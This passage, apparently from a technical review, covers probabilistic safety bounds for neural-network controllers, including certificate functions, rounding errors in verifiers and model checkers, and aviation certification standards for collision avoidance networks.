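The probability of ever reaching $B$ from $s$ is then at most $W(s)$. To see why, let the system run for $k$ steps, but stop it as soon as it fails. By the third condition, the average of $W$ over the states in which the runs end is at most $W(s)$. Every run that failed contributes at least 1 to this average, and every other run contributes at least 0, so the average is at least the probability of failure. Therefore

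$$
P_k(s)\;\le\;\mathbb E\bigl[W(s_{\text{end}})\bigr]\;\le\;W(s).
$$

This holds for every $k$, so $W(s)$ also bounds the probability of failure over unlimited time. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value, and $W$ is called a supermartingale certificate. The test $U(x)\le x$, which checks a finished MDP bound, applies the same idea to a list of cells.

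For a one-dimensional example, suppose an agent stands $x$ metres from a ditch, and its controller always steers away from it. In each step, the agent moves one metre away from the ditch with probability 0.7 and slips one metre towards it with probability 0.3. It fails when $x\le 0$. The function $W(x)=(3/7)^x$ is never negative and is at least 1 in the ditch. Its expected value after one step is

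$$
0.7\left(\tfrac37\right)^{x+1}+0.3\left(\tfrac37\right)^{x-1}=\left(\tfrac37\right)^{x}(0.3+0.7)=\left(\tfrac37\right)^{x},
$$

so it does not rise on average. From 5 m away, the agent therefore falls into the ditch with probability at most $(3/7)^5=0.0145$, which is the exact probability in this case.

Other functions give looser bounds or none. With $0.5^x$, the expected value falls by 5% per step, so this function is also a certificate, with a bound of 0.031 at 5 m. With $0.4^x$, the expected value rises by 3% per step, so the function is not a certificate, and its value at 5 m, 0.010, is below the true probability.

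Here, a few lines of algebra cover an infinite range of positions and unlimited time. A partition into equal-sized cells would need infinitely many cells, and a simulation would have to stop at some point, so it would not detect later failures.

In principle, a perfect certificate always exists, because the true failure probability meets all three conditions. It equals 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere it is the average of its values at the next states. It is hard to find a function that is close to this probability and simple enough to check.

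### Learning the function with a second network

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) surveys methods that train a neural network to be the certificate. A learner fits the network to sampled states, and a verifier searches the whole state space for violations of the certificate's conditions. The learner then trains on any counterexamples, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds none. The guarantee depends only on the final check, so the training does not have to be reliable.

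Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use such a loop to prove that a system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region, with at least a chosen probability $\rho$. Their certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in the unsafe region. Multiplying it by $1-\rho$ gives the form used above, with a failure bound of $1-\rho$. Their third condition is stricter because it requires the certificate's expected value to fall by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches the goal. Since the certificate is never negative, this fall cannot continue forever, so the system must eventually reach the goal or the unsafe region.

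To check this condition, the verifier divides the state space into cells. It computes a bound on the expected next value at the centre of each cell and adds the most that this value could change between the centre and the edge. A steeper certificate needs a larger allowance for this change, and therefore smaller cells. For $\rho=0.999999$, the certificate must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe region.

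Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their examples, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. They also compute tighter limits on how steep the networks can be. They chose a threshold before each attempt, and the table shows the highest probabilities they proved.

| State variables | Test systems | Highest proved probability of success | Average time |
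|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Four | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 s |
| 3 | Triple integrator | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| 3 | Planar robot | 99.99% | 400 s |
| 4 | One | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | Up to 90 min |

Without these two improvements, the same program proved no probability bound above 80% on two of the four two-dimensional systems, and no bound at all on the hardest one.

These failure bounds of one in a million or one in ten thousand are far lower than the few percent that Katz and colleagues proved for the aircraft networks, but the systems are different. The learner also adjusts the controller until the proof succeeds, so the certified controller is not the original one. An engineer assessing a finished controller would need to keep it fixed, which may make a certificate harder to find.

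The proof also requires the controller's output to change gradually with the state. A network that picks the highest-scoring of nine advisories violates this, because its output jumps at every decision boundary. The proof could instead use the action sets from a network verifier if the third condition held for every action in a cell's set.

Abate argues that certificates could ease the explosion in the number of states because they avoid a finite abstraction. So far, the experiments support this only in part. The verifier saves work by checking one condition per cell, without carrying probabilities from cell to cell. But it still has to cover the state space with cells, and Badings and colleagues acknowledge that such checks do not scale with the dimension of the state space.

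### Repairing a certificate after a change

A certificate can become invalid when a new obstacle appears. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the old certificate and controller outside a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, they first adjust only the certificate. If that fails, they also adjust the controller, and as a last resort they retrain both. They then check that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system can cross the box's border.

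On four test systems with five new obstacles, every repair succeeded, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, it took 17.3 times as long on average. The repaired controllers lost 16.2% of the original reward.

The dynamics in this work are deterministic, so the certificate proves that failure is impossible and gives no probability. With random dynamics, a single step could end either inside or outside the box, and the condition on the average would have to combine the two certificates. In the MDP method, a new obstacle leaves the action sets and landing cells unchanged. The program gives the affected cells the value 1 and recalculates the bound, but the controller stays the same and may steer into the obstacle.

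### The probability of a wrong output at one instant

Some work called probabilistic verification concerns a single network output. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume Gaussian inputs and bound the probability that the output satisfies a given property. They divide the input space into boxes, use a verifier to prove that the property holds or fails throughout a box, and calculate each box's probability from the Gaussian distribution. The total probability of the boxes where the property holds is a lower bound, and one minus the total for the boxes where it fails is an upper bound. To find large boxes that the verifier can decide, they sample points near the boundary between good and bad outputs and fit a decision tree to them.

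On nine of the ACAS Xu networks, the two bounds differed by 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation. For one network, the property holds with a probability between 0.985 and 1. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, so scaling to higher dimensions is a problem here too.

These figures ignore dynamics, so they apply to a single instant, like the Reluplex proofs, and do not bound the probability of a collision. Repeating the calculation at each step would not solve this, because the state no longer follows a Gaussian distribution once the network has acted on it. The method could be more useful for bounding the rate of errors that a known type of sensor noise causes in a perception network.

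### Dimension, horizon, tightness and diagnostic detail

| | Cells and an MDP | Simulation | Certificate function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states covered | All | One state or a chosen distribution | All in a chosen region |
| State variables | Up to four in the aircraft model | No limit from the method | Two or three, sometimes four |
| Horizon | Excess can build up with every step | Each run has to end | Unlimited |
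| Source of looseness | Large cells | Too few runs | A poorly fitting function |
| Result if the system is unsafe | A high bound, with a map of where | Actual failing runs | No certificate |

Simulation is the best choice for systems with many state variables. It also gives the tightest bound of the three methods, unless the failure probability is so low that it requires an impractical number of runs. Certificates are strongest on long horizons, since a valid one holds forever without extra computation, and they have produced the lowest proven bounds on small systems. However, a failed search for a certificate gives little information, because the controller may be unsafe, the threshold may be too strict, or training may have failed by chance.

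The MDP gives the most diagnostic detail about a finished controller because it produces a bound for every cell, and its transition and action ranges show which cells to split. However, its worst-case path may be impossible in the real closed loop, whereas a failure in simulation is a sequence of events that the dynamics model allows. Simulating from the cells with the highest bounds can help show whether those bounds come from a dangerous controller or a coarse partition, as the 1,000-run comparison did for the aircraft networks.

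## What the bound certifies for a safety-critical controller

A failure bound is a theorem about a model, so its usefulness for a real aircraft or vehicle depends on whether the model's assumptions hold in reality and whether the bound measures what a safety engineer needs to know.

### The claim and its quantifiers

Let $S_0$ be the region of starting states, $T$ the dynamics model, $\pi$ the controller, $B$ the failure set and $k$ the horizon. A failure bound $p$ means that

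$$
\text{for every } s\in S_0:\qquad \Pr\nolimits_{T,\pi}\bigl(\text{the system enters } B \text{ within } k \text{ steps from } s\bigr)\;\le\; p .
$$

For the aircraft networks, $S_0$ contains every state in the model with 40 seconds to go, $k$ is 40 and $p$ is 0.0605. The bound holds for the worst starting state, so the average probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) over any mixture of starting states is also at most 0.0605, provided the encounters follow the model.

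The bound applies at the start of a run. A few seconds later the system is in another cell, whose own bound may be far higher. An encounter that starts with a bound of 0.0605 can reach a state from which a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is nearly certain. This is consistent with the starting bound because few runs reach such a state.

The bound also covers only the failures that $B$ contains. In the aircraft model, an NMAC can occur only at the moment the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. If they are 150 ft apart vertically at that moment and 50 ft apart two seconds later, they may have an NMAC that the model does not count.

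### Small errors in the transition probabilities

Katz and colleagues limit their guarantee to their dynamics model, which they call a conservative model of how aircraft respond. They leave the effect of other response models to future work. A general limit on that effect follows from the size of the error in a single step.

The total variation distance between two distributions $q$ and $q'$ over the next state is

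$$
d(q,q')=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\bigl|q(s')-q'(s')\bigr| ,
$$

which is also the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the aircraft model, the own aircraft accelerates the wrong way in 20% of the seconds after an alert. If the true figure is 21%, and the most likely acceleration has a probability of 49% instead of 50%, the distance is 0.01.

Suppose the distance is at most $e$ in every state. The two distributions then share at least $1-e$ of their probability, so one can simulate the model and the real system side by side with random draws that send both to the same next state with probability at least $1-e$. They stay together for all $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^k$. One can fail while the other survives only if they have separated, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most

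$$
1-(1-e)^k .
$$

The table applies this limit to the bound of 0.0605 over 40 steps.

| Error per step | Largest shift over 40 steps | Failure bound including the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.331 | 0.392 |
| 5% | 0.871 | 0.932 |

By this argument, an error of one percentage point in the pilot's behaviour could make the true probability more than six times the stated bound. The limit cannot be improved in general, because it is exact when the model never fails but the real system has a 1% chance of failing outright in each step.

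One second of wrong acceleration does not by itself cause an aircraft to collide 30 seconds later. An interval MDP accounts for this because the adversary can shift probability only between outcomes that the dynamics allow.

In the slippery world, suppose the agent stands at (2.5, 4.5), two moves to the left of the pit, and the controller outputs "up" there and nearby. The agent can fall in within two steps only by slipping right twice, which has probability $0.1\cdot0.1=0.01$. If each slip probability may be wrong by 0.01, the general limit gives a bound of $0.01+0.0199=0.0299$. The robust update raises the probability of each slip to the right to 0.11 and gives a smaller bound, $0.11^2=0.0121$.

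Intervals on the probabilities are therefore the better remedy, but someone has to justify them. By the formula used earlier for simulation, estimating a single probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 independent observations. Successive seconds of one flight are not independent, and nobody can record how pilots respond to a system in service before it is deployed. The first intervals would have to come from simulator trials or pilots' responses to older systems.

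Peper and colleagues describe this arrangement as assume-guarantee reasoning, in which an engineer proves a property of one component under stated assumptions about the others. The proof applies only while those assumptions hold, and a new environment can make them false even if the controller stays the same.

### Outcomes that the model leaves out

Total variation distance is useful only if the model and the real system reach the same states, though perhaps with different probabilities. The aircraft model allows three accelerations after each advisory, but a real aircraft can also accelerate at any rate in between. If the model predicts an acceleration of $g/3$ and the pilot accelerates at $0.3g$, the aircraft reaches a state that the model does not contain. The distance is then 1 and the limit above is useless, even though the aircraft has moved almost exactly as predicted.

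The remedy is to let each outcome stand for a range of accelerations and to enlarge the landing region accordingly. For example, the outcome "$g/3$" could cover everything from $g/4$ to $g/3$, the limits Julian and Kochenderfer used for some alerts in their set-based analysis. This adds 2.7 ft/s to the spread of the aircraft's vertical rate after one second. The worst cell in the aircraft partition is 0.78 ft/s wide in that rate, so a landing region would stretch over at least five cells of this width instead of one or two. The result would still be sound, but it would be looser or need many more cells.

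Adding some of the omitted effects to the model would require new outcomes or variables. The countdown to loss of separation falls by exactly one each second, so the model excludes turns and speed changes that would alter that time. The intruder also makes no avoidance manoeuvres. If it carried a similar system, the analysis would have to include that controller and its action sets. The controller receives exact altitudes and vertical rates, so accounting for sensor errors would need one of the methods for estimated states.

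### Accelerations that last longer than a second

The model draws each acceleration independently of the previous one. An intruder that accelerates upwards at $g/8$ for ten seconds goes from level flight to a climb of about 2,400 ft/min, an ordinary manoeuvre. In the model, this has a probability of

$$
\left(\tfrac13\right)^{10}\approx 0.00002 .
$$

Suppose instead that the intruder keeps its acceleration from one second to the next with probability 0.9. The probability that it accelerates upwards for ten seconds in a row is then $\tfrac13\cdot0.9^9=0.13$, more than 7,000 times as high. Both versions give each acceleration a one-third share of all seconds, so comparing those shares with flight data would not distinguish them.

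As with persistent perception errors, intervals on the probabilities would fix this only if they reached almost to 1. The analysis would then be close to the set-based one again.

A better repair is to add the intruder's current acceleration to the state, so that the transition probabilities can depend on it. This triples the number of cells, but the controller does not receive the new variable, so the three copies of each cell have the same action set and verification requires no extra computation.

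It is hard to predict whether persistent intruder accelerations would raise or lower the bound. They take the intruder further from where its present vertical rate would lead, which makes its path harder for the controller to anticipate. But they also spread its final altitude over a wider range, so it is less likely to end up within 100 ft of any given altitude.

The independence assumption is more clearly optimistic for the pilot. In the model, an aircraft under an alert has only a 0.6% chance of accelerating the wrong way for more than half of a ten-second period, because mistakes in single seconds cancel out. A real pilot who has misunderstood the advisory may fly the wrong way for the whole period. Pilot behaviour can greatly affect the risk. In the work on the ACAS X table, slow pilots raised the worst-case probability of an NMAC by a factor of about 30,000.

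One can extend the bound to a small share of such pilots without a new calculation. Suppose 1% of pilots behave arbitrarily and the rest follow the model. In the worst case, every encounter with one of the 1% ends in an NMAC, and the bound becomes $0.99\cdot0.0605+0.01=0.070$. If 20% of pilots behave arbitrarily, the bound rises to 0.25, and a designer would do better to model their behaviour explicitly.

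### Rounding in the verifier and the onboard computer

The soundness proof treats all numbers as exact, but the verifier, the onboard network and the model checker all use floating-point arithmetic. This format stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, and the result of every operation is rounded to fit.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's proof false. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is exact in principle, on networks that classify images. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then used the verifier to find the changed image that came closest to another class, and added random changes of about two ten-millionths to its pixels. This produced images that the network misclassified, although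 the verifier had proved that none existed. Different programs for running the same network rounded differently, so the attack had to be adapted to each one.

The same problem arises along a controller's decision boundaries, where two scores are almost equal. Suppose the verifier proves that "climb" beats "descend" by at least a ten-millionth throughout a cell. If the onboard computer's rounding error is larger than that, it may advise the aircraft to descend in a cell whose action set contains only "climb". The failure bound is then based on an incomplete action set.

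A safety margin prevents this. If rounding changes each onboard score by at most $\delta$, the action with the highest computed score has a true score no more than $2\delta$ below the best. The verifier can keep every action that comes within $2\delta$ of the best score at some point in the cell, provided it also allows for its own rounding. Since $\delta$ is tiny, this adds actions only in cells next to a decision boundary. The margin requires a proven value of $\delta$, and Jia and Rinard warn that tuning a verifier's parameters by hand does not solve the problem.

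A verifier can be sound for a network as a mathematical function without being sound for the network as a particular computer runs it (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. In double precision, with rounding downwards, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Graphics processors may add terms in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

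Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks with a hidden switch that reacts to the order or precision of the operations. Such a network behaves well as a mathematical function but misbehaves on the chosen hardware. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Someone has to plant the switch, and an honestly trained network is unlikely to contain one, but the result matters when a manufacturer relies on verification to accept a network bought from a supplier.

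An avionics computer is an easier case than a graphics processor if its designers fix the precision and order of the operations, because interval arithmetic that uses the same precision and order, and rounds outwards, then gives intervals that contain the computed scores. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error. Another option is to run a general software verifier on the code that evaluates the network, although earlier attempts had mixed results, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

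### Rounding in the model checker

Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used three model checkers to test whether a probability in a small model is at most 1/2. The true probability is $\tfrac12+10^{-18}$. PRISM wrongly returned true in its default setting, and Storm and mcsta did so even with algorithms that are sound in theory. Their floating-point numbers are not precise enough to distinguish this probability from 1/2, so the excess of $10^{-18}$ is lost in rounding.

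Hartmanns cites the failure of a Patriot missile battery during the Gulf War to show that such errors can matter. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, and 1/10 has no exact binary representation. After 100 hours of operation, the accumulated error put the battery's estimate of an incoming missile's position off by more than half a kilometre, and 28 people died.

He solves this by rounding every operation in the safe direction, which modern processors support. Kohlen and colleagues later did the same in their verified implementation.

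For the aircraft model, rounding error in the probability update is negligible. An update adds nine products of positive numbers, and each operation in double precision changes its result by about one part in $10^{16}$. After 40 updates, the relative error is below one part in ten trillion, which cannot change any digit of 0.0605.

Rounding matters more when it affects a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a landing region overlaps a cell. If the region's edge falls on a cell boundary and the computer rounds it inwards, the program may miss a landing cell, which could have the value 1. The remedy is again to round outwards.

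### From encounters to flight hours

The bound of 0.0605 is a probability per encounter. Aviation safety targets usually refer to flight hours, and converting one into the other requires the number of encounters per hour:

$$
\text{NMACs per flight hour}=\text{encounters per flight hour}\times\text{average probability of an NMAC per encounter}.
$$

Suppose an aircraft has one encounter of the modelled kind every 200 flight hours. The rate is then at most $0.0605/200 \approx 0.0003$ per hour. In quieter airspace, with one encounter every 20,000 hours, the bound would be a hundred times lower for the same controller.

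The average would also be lower than 0.0605, because most encounters do not start in the worst cell. A model of how encounters begin would give each starting cell a weight, and the weighted average of the cells' bounds is also a sound bound. The weights have to account for encounters that begin late, for instance because the intruder comes out of a turn. If 1% of encounters begin in cells with a bound of 1, those encounters alone add 0.01 to the average.

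Risk also accumulates over repeated encounters. If each encounter has a 0.0605 probability of an NMAC, the probability of at least one NMAC in 20 independent encounters is 71%. Certification based on the bound for a single encounter therefore also needs a figure for how often encounters occur.

### The risk ratio

Engineers usually judge a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio. They take a large set of encounters and compare the probability of an NMAC with and without the system:

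$$
\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\Pr(\text{NMAC with the system})}{\Pr(\text{NMAC without the system})} .
$$

A value of 0.1 means the system prevents nine out of ten NMACs on balance. Suppose 400 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system, and 40 do with it. Of these 40, perhaps 25 would have happened anyway and the system caused the other 15 by moving an aircraft into danger. Engineers report the NMACs caused by the system separately as induced risk, since pilots would lose trust in a system that often created conflicts.

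A failure bound gives only an upper limit on the numerator. Bounding the ratio also requires a lower limit on the denominator, which the same method can compute for a controller that never alerts, using minima instead of maxima.

For the aircraft model, a rough calculation by hand is possible. Suppose both aircraft start level at the same altitude with 40 seconds to go, and no alert ever comes. In each second, the own aircraft accelerates at $\pm g/3$ with probability 0.66 and the intruder at $\pm g/8$ with probability 2/3. An acceleration $a$ with $j$ seconds left changes the final altitude difference by $a\,(j-\tfrac12)$. If one ignores the model's limits on vertical speed, the variance of the final altitude difference is

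$$
\sigma^2=\Bigl[0.66\left(\tfrac g3\right)^2+\tfrac23\left(\tfrac g8\right)^2\Bigr]\sum_{j=1}^{40}\left(j-\tfrac12\right)^2\approx(1{,}360\text{ ft})^2 .
$$

The sum of so many random terms is approximately normal, so the probability of ending less than 100 ft apart is about $200/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})=0.059$.

With the networks in control, the bound for level flight is 0.0473. Compared with the risk without alerts, this proves only that the risk ratio for this starting state is at most about 0.8. The true ratio may be much lower, because 0.0473 is the highest bound at any altitude and includes overapproximation. Most of these encounters would end safely without any alert, so a bound of about 5% does not mean that the system resolves 95% of conflicts.

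The calculation also shows how strongly the absolute numbers depend on the model. Real aircraft in cruise hold their altitude, so two at the same level would almost certainly still be at the same level 40 seconds later, and the probability without a system would be close to 1, not 0.059. Without a system, the model's random accelerations therefore make this encounter look much less dangerous than it is. With the system, they may make it look more dangerous, because the aircraft keeps wandering after the controller has resolved the conflict.

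### The one-in-a-billion target

Designers of large aircraft have to show that a catastrophic equipment failure is extremely improbable, which by convention means a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The figure of 0.0605 can't be judged against this target because the two numbers measure different things.

The target covers dangers that the aircraft's own equipment creates, such as the loss of all flight controls, while the bound covers encounters in which two aircraft are already converging and even a fully working system may not separate them. Most near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, also do not result in an actual collision.

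The target would apply to a fault that makes the equipment dangerous, such as a damaged memory chip that causes false advisories. Aviation standards give numerical probabilities for such hardware faults but not for design errors in software. For software, they require more rigorous development where an error would have worse consequences. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that the committee for the new aviation standard on machine learning takes the same view of networks. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

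More computing power alone could not get the method to such small numbers either. Keeping the general limit on model error below $10^{-9}$ over 40 steps would require transition probabilities correct to within $2.5\cdot10^{-11}$, and nobody knows a pilot's behaviour that accurately.

### What certification rules ask of formal proof

Conventional certification of aircraft software relies on tracing every part of the code to a requirement that a person wrote. A network's weights come from training and lack this link to requirements, which the SAE and EUROCAE committee identifies as one of the main gaps in current standards. A failure bound is attractive because it concerns the network's behavior and doesn't require interpreting the weights.

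Certification of conventional software already accepts formal analysis as evidence. DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets developers use it instead of tests for some objectives, if the method is sound and they justify its assumptions. Collins Aerospace (2019), an avionics manufacturer, said in a presentation that formal methods may satisfy certification objectives and can replace some but not all testing.

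A proof under DO-333 typically shows that software meets its requirements. Proving which advisories a network can give in a region of states is this kind of proof, provided it accounts for rounding in the onboard computer. The failure bound also depends on how pilots and intruder aircraft behave, so it belongs more naturally in the safety assessment of the whole system, where engineers already make assumptions about the environment.

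The new standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is unfinished. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on a draft and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue sets objectives for development, so a failure bound could be used only as evidence that a system meets one of those objectives.

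It covers only networks that are trained by supervised learning, in which the network imitates given examples, and that stay fixed after training. The VerticalCAS networks meet the training condition because they imitate a table, but controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like those of Bacci and Parker, do not. The committee has left such controllers to a second issue, and EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps for June 2027.

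The standard's first issue also applies only up to development assurance level C. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for functions with no effect on safety. A system whose wrong advice could steer one aircraft into another would probably need a higher level than C, so the first issue would exclude the application for which this method is best known.

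EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover systems that assist a person and systems that work in a team with one, and a second proposal is to apply them to individual fields of aviation. A collision avoidance system that advises a pilot would fall under one of these two types of system.

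EASA has also examined formal methods in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project with Collins Aerospace that studied how these methods could help assure that a network has learned what it should. Collins Aerospace (2023) presents them as an anticipated means of compliance for several certification objectives. The project's example network estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. It issues no commands, so the example did not test proofs about a closed loop.

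The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not explain how to obtain approval. NASA (2024) compiled the kinds of evidence that an assurance case for a learned aircraft component would need. A failure bound would be one of several items in such a case, alongside evidence that the dynamics model is realistic.

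### What engineers can do with the bound

Under the stated model, every simplification in the analysis raises the bound, so an engineer who relies on it errs on the safe side. The case for the method therefore does not depend on an authority accepting 0.0605 as a final figure.

Katz and colleagues also suggest using the bounds of individual cells to find regions where the controller needs adjustment. Where simulations confirm a high bound, comparing the controller with the best possible one shows whether better advisories would help. After retraining, recalculating the bounds shows whether the repair has created a weakness elsewhere.

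This use has already uncovered one error, the bounds error in Katz and colleagues' policy generation. Such an error can barely change average performance if it affects states that simulations rarely visit, but a calculation over all cells includes those states.

Engineers can also vary the dynamics model to find out which assumptions matter most. The action sets depend only on the network, so when the pilot's error rate changes, only the probabilities need recalculating. Each calculation takes ten days, so a study of ten response models would take more than three months on the same machine. The smaller problem with a fixed intruder rate is better suited to such a study.

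A controller with an upper bound of 0.05 on its failure probability may be safer than one with a bound of 0.03, because overapproximation may have inflated its bound more. The comparison is conclusive only if the upper bound for one controller lies below a proven lower bound for the other from the same starting state.

Finally, a monitor could look up the current cell's bound while the system runs and pass control to a backup when the bound reaches a threshold. The argument used for certificate functions also limits the probability of this happening. Under the model, the expected bound after a step is never higher than the current bound, so a run that starts in a cell with a bound of 0.0605 reaches a cell with a bound of 0.5 or more with probability at most $0.0605/0.5=12.1\%$.

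Such a monitor would need a lot of memory. Even the smaller problem has 12 million cells, and storing a four-byte number for each takes 48 MB, compared with 103 KB for the networks. Since the networks exist to save memory on board, the full map of bounds is more likely to stay on the ground.
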